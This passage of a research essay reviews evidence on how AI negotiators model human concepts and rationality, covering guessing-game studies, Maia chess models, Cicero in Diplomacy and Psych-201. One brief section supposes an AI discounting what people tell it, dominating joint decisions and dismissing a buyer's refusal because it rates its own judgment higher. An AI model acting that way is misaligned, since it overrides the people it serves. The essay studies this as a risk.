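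Such an AI could still misunderstand what the homeowner means by "the same". Human writing shows how people generally use the phrase, but this homeowner may use it differently. The AI might also understand the phrase in conversation but use a simpler measure when it plans. For example, it could accurately describe the homeowner's attachment to their neighbours, then compare deals by building height because that is what its forecasting software reports.

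Dennett thinks that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want, and two interpretations may be equally good. If the homeowner's wish is like this, the AI can't use its greater intelligence to work out which interpretation is correct, but it can still look for a deal that is good under both.

### Evidence that models develop shared concepts

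Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and systems that learn from either can recover what lies behind them.

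The evidence comes from comparing which items each network represents as similar. One common measure, *neighbour overlap*, is the share of an item's closest neighbours that are the same in both networks. For example, if the item is a picture and its caption, and four of the ten items closest to it in one network are also among the ten closest in the other, the overlap is 40%.

Later work has narrowed the claim. A network with more internal dimensions has more ways to resemble another by chance, so researchers calibrate the similarity scores to correct for this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenged the original evidence on these grounds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that after calibration, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth disappears from centred kernel alignment,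 which compares the overall pattern of similarities. The evidence is therefore stronger for convergence on which things are close to each other than for convergence on everything else.

Two networks can give every item the same nearest neighbour and still place the items at different distances. Suppose one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Their nearest-neighbour overlap is 100%, but the third item is 2 away from its neighbour in one and 29 away in the other. This matters for bargaining because an AI and a homeowner could similarly agree that losing the people next door is more like losing the quiet than like repainting a door, and still disagree about how much quiet would make up for losing them.

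Researchers still dispute how to read these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity looked at relationships between items at the local scale but used measures that depend on exact geometry at the global scale. Some of the apparent lack of global convergence could therefore come from the choice of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

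*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without necessarily converging on reality. Similar structures might be enough for an AI negotiator, which needs to share concepts with the human. Convergence on reality could even make this harder where the human is wrong. For example, a perfectly accurate model would not contain the ghosts a human believes in, or the close-knit community they think still exists on their street after it has broken up.

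Similarity between two AI systems is only indirect evidence that either resembles people. Many systems learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may be converging partly on human ways of categorizing things. That would strengthen the case that they share our concepts, though it would also make it less likely that they are discovering reality independently.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a more direct test. If models are approaching an ideal representation of reality that human brains share, then the factors that push them towards it, such as scale, should also make their representations more like human brain activity. Even a close match wouldn't show that a model and a person would agree on which deals keep a street "the same". A more relevant test would give both the same descriptions of changed streets, including some that keep the façades but lose the neighbours,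 and compare which ones they count as the same.

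## How rational AI models take people to be

Even when an AI and a human mean the same things by their words, the AI has to judge how far ahead the human is thinking. Suppose the buyer in the machine sale says that the date matters most. A straightforward buyer says this because it is true. A more calculating buyer expects the seller to charge extra for whatever the buyer asks for, and so says this when the date is the issue they care about less.

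Suppose that straightforward buyers always tell the truth, calculating buyers always say the opposite, and the AI starts with a 0.30 probability that this buyer is the date type. If the AI thinks 90% of buyers are straightforward, the buyer's statement raises that probability to 0.79. If it thinks half of them are, the probability stays at 0.30. If it thinks only 20% are, the probability falls to 0.10, and the AI concludes that an honest buyer is hiding a concern about price.

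### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists study how far ahead people think with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *Level-k reasoning* ranks players by how many steps of "what will they think I will do" they take:

- A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages about 50.
- A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, which is 33.
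- A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33, and so picks 22.
- A level-3 player expects 22 and picks 15.

Each further step lowers the guess by a third, towards 0. Everyone picking 0 is the game's equilibrium, because nobody can then do better by picking another number.

Real people stop long before they reach 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, no student chose 0 and the average guess was 36.73, which made the winning number about 24.5. A player who chose 0 would have lost to anyone who picked a whole number from 1 to 48. A level-2 player would have come close to winning, while a level-5 player would have picked 7 and probably lost.

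Being able to reason further than the students helps a player only if the player also knows how far the students reason. The best number of reasoning steps also depends on the group. In a later experiment, audiences at academic conferences averaged 18.98, which puts the winning number near 13, so a level-3 player does better against them than a level-2 player.

When the game has only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose, and a player who notices this needs no model of the opponent. Few people notice. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a study in which 10% of students and 37% of conference attendees chose 0. They also gave the two-player game to five language models, and according to a GPT-4o classifier, none of the 500 explanations identified why 0 can't lose. Negotiations are more like the larger game, because the best offer depends on what the other side will accept.

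### When deeper reasoning pays in a negotiation

Thinking further ahead can help a negotiator reveal what it wants as well as hide it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied this in *Negotiating with other minds*, using computer agents that played a board game called Colored Trails. Each player has four coloured chips and a goal on a 5-by-5 board, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. Players score 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each chip they have left. They take turns proposing trades without knowing each other's goals. A trade can help both players because they may need different colours.

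The agents differed in their "order" of theory of mind. A zero-order agent learns which offers succeed without attributing goals to its partner. A first-order agent works out what the partner's goals might be. A second-order agent also considers what the partner will infer about the agent's goals from the agent's offers.

First-order theory of mind had limited benefits in these simulations, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal because it let agents choose offers that communicated their own interests. In the machine sale, an AI that keeps conceding on the date but holds firm on price shows an attentive buyer which trade is available.

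Deeper reasoning does stop helping at some point. In an earlier study of single-offer negotiations, de Weerd and colleagues found that first-order and second-order agents won larger shares, but agents gained nothing more beyond the second order. The benefit also depends on the type of game. They describe another group's simulations, in which only the deepest reasoners survived in a game of hide-and-seek. In a game where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the stable population was two-thirds second-order and one-third first-order. A negotiation has elements of both games, so an AI can't assume that more steps of reasoning are always better.

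Experience can also replace some of this reasoning. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, had agents repeatedly play a three-player version of the game. Theory of mind brought little benefit when the board, chips and goals stayed the same, because agents could learn which offers worked. It helped more when all three changed every time. A company that sells the same machine to thousands of similar buyers may do well by counting which offers succeed, while an AI negotiating an unusual contract has to think more about what the other side wants.

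These agents model only part of a capability gap. In the 2022 study, each agent predicts others by working out what it would do in their position, and the simulation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. So an agent can reason a step or two further than its partner, but it never faces a partner who misunderstands the rules or miscounts the points.

The 2015 study also tested people. De Weerd and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that people take an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning in one-off games such as guessing two-thirds of the average. But their own participants used second-order theory of mind, without being told to, when they negotiated with second-order computer agents. An AI that estimated how deeply people reason from guessing games could underestimate them in a negotiation. It would do better to revise the estimate as it watches the person's offers, as de Weerd and colleagues'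 agents do.

### What models expect from humans and from other AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used the guessing game to test whether language models expect less of humans than of AIs. Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of the same prompt, in which the opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, making 4,200 trials in all.

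In Kim's count, 21 of the models clearly distinguished between the opponents. They typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. A player would guess 20 if it expected humans to average 30, and 0 if it expected AIs to reason all the way to the equilibrium. Two Gemini models also guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim excluded them because their guesses rose when the opponents were "like you", in one case only from 10 to 10.5. Including them, 23 of the 28 models expected deeper reasoning from AIs than from humans. The exceptions were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which typically guessed 50 against everyone.

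Kim also concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The median guess was 0 against both kinds of AI opponent, and the means were 5.4 against other AIs and 3.7 against AIs "like you". The lower mean against AIs "like you" may reflect more certainty about how they will play rather than a higher opinion of them, because a model that expects its opponents to reason exactly as it does can see that any shared guess above 0 would be too high.

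Kim calls the pattern "self-awareness", defined as changing strategy according to the type of opponent. The test is too weak to support that label, because a program with only the rule "20 against humans, 0 against AIs" would pass.

The models could also be repeating published results. Researchers have reported human guesses in this game for three decades, often explaining why perfectly rational players would choose 0. A model that has memorized these results could produce Kim's pattern without making any new judgment about people. The results would still help it win the guessing game, but they would help less in a negotiation over a contract that nobody has studied.

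Kim worked alone and without outside funding, and tested only one game with one wording of the prompt. The models' guesses differed greatly between opponents described as human and opponents described as AIs, which is good evidence that models distinguish the two in this setting. But the models never played against real people, so the study doesn't show whether their estimate of humans is accurate.

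### Whether the models overestimate people

Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models descriptions of the opponents from 16 earlier experiments and collected 50 guesses per model for each. The models usually guessed lower than the original human participants had, and the researchers concluded that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a news article about the study, goes further and reports that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

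The data don't support such a general claim. A player who predicted the human average perfectly would still guess below it, because the winning number is a fraction of the average. It is fairer to compare the models' guesses with the winning number, as the table does for the four games with many players for which Alekseenko and colleagues report the human average. The winning number was half the average in the first game and two-thirds of the average in the others.

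| Human opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students from various faculties (half) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
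| Academic conference audiences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

A model that guessed below the winning number expected people to choose lower numbers than they did, so it overestimated their reasoning. The models overestimated people in 11 of the 20 cases and underestimated them in the other nine. All five models overestimated the students in Nagel's two-thirds game, but four of the five underestimated the economics students. Llama 4 Maverick overestimated every group, while the two GPT models each underestimated three of the four.

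By the same standard, Kim's typical guess of 20 is somewhat low for Nagel's students and almost exactly right for the economics students. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that its simulated players reasoned only at level 0 to level 1, lower than human players. The guessing game therefore doesn't show that language models generally overestimate people.

All five models adjusted in the right direction, guessing lower against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, which asks questions with tempting wrong answers. In the two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8 against high scorers and 28 against low scorers. But the size of the models' guesses was less reliable. When Alekseenko and colleagues reworded the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22 to 34, and Gemini's fell from 15 to 7. If an AI's estimate of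 a buyer changed this much with the wording of its instructions, it could reach different deals with the same buyer.

The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the models may have been partly playing the role of a student. The study therefore doesn't directly test what an AI expects from people it considers less capable.

### Predicting choices between gambles

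The evidence that models overestimate people's rationality is stronger for simple choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so by this definition it is the rational choice over a certain $4, although many people would take the $4.

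The researchers compared five models with human choices on 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had done.

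The form of the question may explain part of this gap. Suppose 65% of people choose the better gamble. The best prediction for any one person is that they will choose it, so a model could predict the better gamble every time without believing that everyone picks it. But when Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option, the same pattern appeared with slightly lower correlations, so the form of the question can't explain the whole gap.

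The pattern also depended on step-by-step reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with the benchmark fell to 0.28. This could be a kind of projection, in which a model works out the better option and then expects people to have done the same. Reasoning still made GPT-4o better at predicting people, raising its correlation with their choices from 0.48 to 0.61. A negotiating AI should therefore keep reasoning, but separate its own solution from its prediction of what the human will choose.

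Liu and colleagues then tested how models infer preferences from choices, which is the task that matters most for learning values. The models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for instance, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking.

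But people make these inferences as if the chooser were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. The test also had no real chooser whose preferences could show who was right. An AI that interprets choices as people do may expect too few mistakes, which amounts to setting the rationality parameter β too high.

### Ranking people low and still rating them too high

Kim's results and those of Liu and colleagues can both be right, because an AI can rank humans below itself and still rate them too highly. Suppose an AI picks the better of two packages 98% of the time and believes the buyer does so 88% of the time, when the true figure is 62%. The AI correctly ranks the buyer as less reliable than itself but overestimates the buyer's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

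In the earlier two-package example, an AI that believed the 88% figure would raise its probability of the date type from 0.30 to 0.76 after one choice of the early date. The true figure justifies raising it only to 0.41. This calculation depends only on the AI's estimate of the buyer, not on how the AI compares with the buyer.

The ranking could matter more for how the AI treats the buyer. Kim suggests that models that rate human reasoning poorly may discount what people tell them or dominate joint decisions, though the experiment didn't test this. In the same negotiation, an AI might treat a careless offer as a considered statement of the buyer's values and then dismiss a refusal because it rates its own judgment higher.

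"Rationality" also covers several abilities. Choosing between gambles requires weighing payoffs and probabilities, while the guessing game requires predicting other players. A buyer may be good at anticipating a seller's tactics and still misjudge the cost of ten years of repairs. Alekseenko and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more deeply in some types of games than in others. An AI therefore can't assume that a buyer's ability on one task applies to everything the buyer does.

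An AI negotiator would need to update its estimate of a person's rationality as it learns how they handle each part of the deal, and models may not be good at this. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models used human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy in response to the last result, but applied them more rigidly and responded less to changes in the game. The study doesn't show what the models believed about their opponents, but a negotiator that adapts slowly would have trouble correcting a mistaken first impression.

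### People play differently against an AI

An accurate estimate of how people treat each other may not predict how they treat an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for money, against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone shared the prize.

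The students had overestimated their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. This mistake did not hurt the students' results, because when two of three players choose 50, any lower guess wins. Against 17 opponents who all chose 50, a guess of 0 would have lost.

The order of the games might explain some of the change, since the students always played against people first and could have thought more about the game by the time they faced the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with the relevant game against people, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zero guesses still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the increase was only borderline significant.

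If people do guess lower against AIs, a model that has learned from games between people will guess too high. In a large group, a fall in the human average from 29 to 23 would lower the winning number from about 19 to 15. In the machine sale, a buyer who thinks the AI is a brilliant strategist might hide priorities they would have told a human seller, or accept a poor deal because resisting seems hopeless. The AI therefore needs to estimate what the buyer thinks of it, which takes second-order theory of mind.

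The language models in these experiments date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge people better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) includes an 18-player guessing game, but its prompt doesn't specify whether the other players are human. *BehaviorBench* (2026) is a more direct test, because models play several rounds against real people's recorded guesses and learn after each whether they won. A model can't succeed there just by reasoning further than people do. But the recorded guesses can't change in response to the model, so even a model that does well may misjudge people who know they are facing an AI.

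## Learning to predict people from records of their behaviour

An AI could learn to predict people from records of what they have done, instead of guessing how they reason. It would not have to resemble them, as long as the records were good enough. Chess is the clearest test of this idea because chess programs, or engines, have beaten the best human players for about 20 years, and people of every level have left records of more than a billion online games.

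### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a weak human

A grandmaster might try to predict a beginner's moves by looking fewer moves ahead. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this method in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), using Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time. They made 15 versions that searched between 1 and 15 steps ahead, and used each to predict moves that people had made on the website Lichess.

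The researchers used nine sets of test games, one for each band of 100 rating points from the 1100s to the 1900s. A rating summarises how strong a player's results are. The Lichess average was 1525. Each set contained 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

Limiting how far Stockfish searched did not make it play like a weak human. The versions tested matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched furthest did best at almost every level of human skill, so even for predicting weak players, Stockfish worked best at full strength.

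Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, can be weakened by stopping its training early. Its best version matched 46% of human players' moves, but weakening it didn't make it match weak players in particular. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained the same kind of neural network on human games to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They called it Maia and made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players in one rating band. Each version was most accurate for players at or near the level it had learned from, peaking at 51% to 53%. The lowest accuracy, when the version trained on players rated in the 1900s predicted the moves of players rated in the 1100s, was still 46%.

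The versions of Maia trained on chess players rated around 1100 and around 1900 chose the same move 65% of the time, more often than either agreed with any engine. Weak players apparently choose moves more like those of strong players than those of a machine of any strength. An AI that treats a less capable human as a weaker version of itself may therefore misjudge the kind of mistakes the human makes, even if it is right about how many.

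Letting Maia search through possible continuations before predicting a move also made it less accurate, by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search finds strong moves that the player being predicted may not have seen.

### Why mistakes are harder to predict than good moves

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with a single one, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The table shows the percentage of human moves that this model and the earlier programs predicted correctly.

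| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 3 steps | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 steps | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, a very strong version | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia, trained on the 1100s | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia, trained on the 1900s | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which reached 57.1% on a different test set, where Maia-2 scored 52.0%. Unlike Maia-2, it also takes the last few positions as input, which helped substantially. People follow plans, so their earlier moves are evidence about the next one.

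None of these models can come close to 100% accuracy, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Bad moves are especially hard to predict because, as Tang and colleagues explain, people try to avoid them, which makes them more random than good moves. Suppose 60% of players find the one good move in a position, and the other 40% split evenly among ten bad ones. The best single prediction is the good move, which is right for 60% of players and wrong for everyone who errs, even if the model's estimate of how often people err is exact.

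A negotiator can still use such a model, because it gives a probability for every move as well as a single best guess. It might correctly assign a 40% chance to a buyer misreading a clause without predicting which misreading will occur. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict only whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network predicted blunders considerably better than simpler methods did.

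A model can imitate weak players while still encoding the knowledge needed to play better. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 in positions where it predicts that weak players will blunder and strong players will find the best move. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever skill level Maia-2 was imitating. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its rate of choosing the best move at the lowest skill setting from 14% to 83%.

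Maia-2 therefore still contains the information about a threat while it predicts that a player will overlook it. The experiments on the curse of knowledge showed that people find this difficult. A machine can apparently learn to do it from enough examples, at least in chess, where ratings measure skill precisely, but no such rating exists for skill at reading contracts.

### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

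Chess players have nothing to negotiate about, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need each other's help to win it. They make agreements that the rules don't enforce, then all move at once.

Leela became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. This works in a two-player game with strictly opposed interests because some strategy exists that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play can find it without any data about people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) explains that self-play offers no such guarantee when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. Copies of a program can settle on conventions that work perfectly among themselves but mean nothing to a human, and if they could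 send messages, they would almost certainly not end up using English.

Staying close to human play also helps against human-like opponents when players can't talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a program that started from human games and then practised against itself. Stopping the practice early made the program more effective against human-like opponents, as did taking its candidate moves from a fixed model of human play throughout training.

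Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that keeps planning close to human behaviour. It first learns a human *policy* from records, meaning the probability that a person would take each action. It then looks for a new policy that maximises

expected value − λ × (distance from the human policy)

The distance is a KL divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. λ sets how much the planner loses by departing from what people do. The best policy has a simple form:

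P(action) is proportional to human probability × exp(value ÷ λ)

The planner copies people when λ is very large and takes the most valuable action, whatever people would do, when λ is close to 0. If the human policy gave every action the same probability, the formula would reduce to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. The method therefore extends that rule with a record of what people tend to do, regardless of how valuable those actions are.

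Suppose a buyer in the machine sale who cares most about the date is about to reply to the seller's first offer. The table compares three predictions, using invented records of how such buyers have replied before.

| Buyer's reply | Share in the records | Points for the buyer | Prediction with λ = 40 | Prediction with λ = 10 | Boltzmann rule with β = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest halfway on both issues | 70% | 50 | 72% | 60% | 11% |
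| Push only for a lower price | 25% | 40 | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Offer the seller's price for an early date | 5% | 70 | 8% | 32% | 84% |

The Boltzmann rule alone predicts that the buyer will probably propose the trade, because it is worth the most, but the records show that hardly anyone thinks of it. By combining the two, the AI can expect the familiar reply while allowing for some chance that this buyer will think of the trade.

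A program can use the same formula to predict the other players' moves and choose its own. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version of it to train an agent called Diplodocus to play Diplomacy without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

Cicero combined this kind of planning with a language model to negotiate in English. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations and wrote messages to support its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

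Cicero is strong evidence that an AI can learn to bargain with people from human data, but the rules of Diplomacy set every player's goal. Cicero had to work out which plan a player was following and whether to trust them. An AI selling a machine also has to work out what the buyer wants.

### Language models and Psych-201

Maia and Cicero each learned a single game. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well general language models predict people's behaviour across much of experimental psychology. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is an English word.

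A model reads the transcript and gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. A model that gives the actual response 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30. The best model averaged 1.557, about the score for giving every actual response 21%.

Binz and colleagues compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with *post-trained* versions of the same models, which have had further training, for example to follow instructions or to reason step by step. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained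 to process images.

These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. But in the Qwen family, where the researchers followed the gap over time, it grew with each generation:

- Qwen2: 0.02
- Qwen2.5: 0.04
- Qwen3: 0.13
- Qwen3.5: 0.16

The base models improved over the same period, so newer language models seem to learn more about how people behave and then lose more of it in post-training.

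Binz and colleagues found that a model's top prediction was right less often after post-training, so post-training does more than make models too sure of themselves. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This fits the earlier evidence that models expect people to choose between gambles more rationally than they do.

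All the models in the study are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The most capable commercial models might behave differently, and outsiders usually can't check because companies rarely release the base versions. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) also cites an exception to the finding, a study of single models in one setting where reasoning brought them closer to people.

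Further training on human behaviour can also improve the fit. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That gain is larger than any of the average losses from post-training, though the estimate is imprecise. A company could use an ordinary assistant to talk to a buyer and a separate model like Centaur to predict what the buyer will do.

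### What people like and what people do

Assistants learn partly from human judgments about which of two answers is better. This makes them less like humans because, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, people often prefer answers they would not have written themselves.

A standard objective for this training has the same form as the one for Diplomacy. It starts from a model's existing probabilities and multiplies each by exp(reward ÷ λ), where the reward measures how much people like an answer. Suppose 60% of people would answer a question briefly and 40% thoroughly, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If readers prefer the thorough answer by one unit of reward and λ = 1, training raises the probability of a thorough answer from 40% to 64%. Readers then like the model's answers more on average, but the model predicts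 less accurately how people would answer.

Preference training would improve the prediction only if the rewards happened to correct the model's existing errors about people. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a correction in three datasets of human preferences and found no consistent sign of it.

The researchers also trained two language models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving popular answers more weight made the models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning unequal weights at random had the same effect. The unequal weighting itself therefore made the predictions worse, regardless of which answers it favoured. The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on predicting written answers, so the size of the effect could differ for bargaining.

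### Simulated negotiators who never settle

An AI might rehearse a negotiation by having a language model play the human. Andric argues that this role requires a *sampler*, which produces the range of things people plausibly do, but that developers have trained the model to be a *solver*, which finds the best answer. His experiments test whether a solver is also a good sampler.

In each run, an authority and four affected parties negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one of the five could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. At the end, the authority decided anything they had not settled. Two scenarios were about limits on trading by banks, and a third was about electricity cuts in an emergency. Language models from four families played all the parts.

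The models failed to reach agreement in 314 of the 315 simulated negotiations in which they kept no notes, including all 135 in which they could reason privately before each turn. In one setup, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on all 225 turns. DeepSeek V3.2 looked much more human in the electricity scenario. The parties it simulated softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same course, but all 15 ended without a deal. Someone who checked only whether the simulated people behaved in varied ways would have approved the model.

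Agreement was possible under these rules. When the models updated short notes about concessions and open issues before choosing each move, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. A simple program that used no language model and conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs.

Andric didn't have human groups play the same game, so nobody knows how often they would settle. The parties lost nothing by letting the authority decide, so people might also refuse to compromise. He cites research in which real American negotiations over regulations reached full consensus about a third of the time. Both a rate near zero and the results with notes, where some models compromised nearly every time, are hard to reconcile with that figure. An AI that rehearsed against such a simulation could conclude that its human partner will never compromise or nearly always will, depending on a small change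 to the prompt.

### From the average person to the one at the table

Even a perfect model of people in general might predict one buyer poorly. Binz and colleagues tested the usual remedy, describing the person to the model, by adding each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where they had them. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The descriptions helped no more in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where the participant's age should have been useful.

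A *digital twin* uses much more information. It is a model of one person, built from that person's own answers to predict how they would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a well-known set of twins based on 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. The twins' accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 when measured against how consistently the participants repeated their own answers.

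These numbers can mislead, because a twin can be accurate without using any information about its person. If 80 of 100 buyers care most about price, twins that all predict "price" are right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 buyers who would want the trade. A better test is whether twins differ from one another in the same way their people do. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same questions, as well as the twins' accuracy.

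*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) applies a similar test to personality questionnaires. The models received either text a person had written or that person's measured personality profile. The study compared the models' predictions for each person with their predictions for people in general, and looked separately at people who scored unusually high or low on a trait. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise concludes that richer descriptions of a person do not make a model faithful to that individual.

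A model can predict individuals to some extent, given enough records of their behaviour. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on a single player's games raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs far less data because it first learns from a group of well-documented players and then finds which of them a newcomer resembles. With 20 of the newcomer's games, or about 800 positions, this matching improved accuracy by more than 1.9 percentage points.

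A typical negotiation has only 5 to 30 moves, so it provides less data than one of those games. An AI could still match a new buyer to similar buyers it has met before, much as the chess method does. This helps most with ordinary buyers. If a buyer wants something that no earlier buyer wanted, the records won't contain anyone similar.

### What a good prediction leaves open

Chess players are trying to win, so a move that loses a winning position is clearly a mistake. Records of negotiations don't include the buyers' goals, so a model can predict buyers' choices accurately without knowing which reflect their values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more records of the same kind wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

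Maia-2's skill setting suggests one way to separate the two. Raising it shows what a stronger player would do in the same position. Both players want to win, so the difference between their moves reflects skill. An AI with a similar model of buyers could predict what a more experienced buyer would choose in this buyer's place. That would come close to what Harsanyi calls the buyer's true preferences, but only if experienced and inexperienced buyers want the same things, and they may well not. Many experienced buyers are purchasing managers with a budget to protect, while a first-time buyer may own the idle factory. Raising the skill setting would then change the tastes along with the reasoning, and the AI would conclude that the factory owner ought to care more about price.

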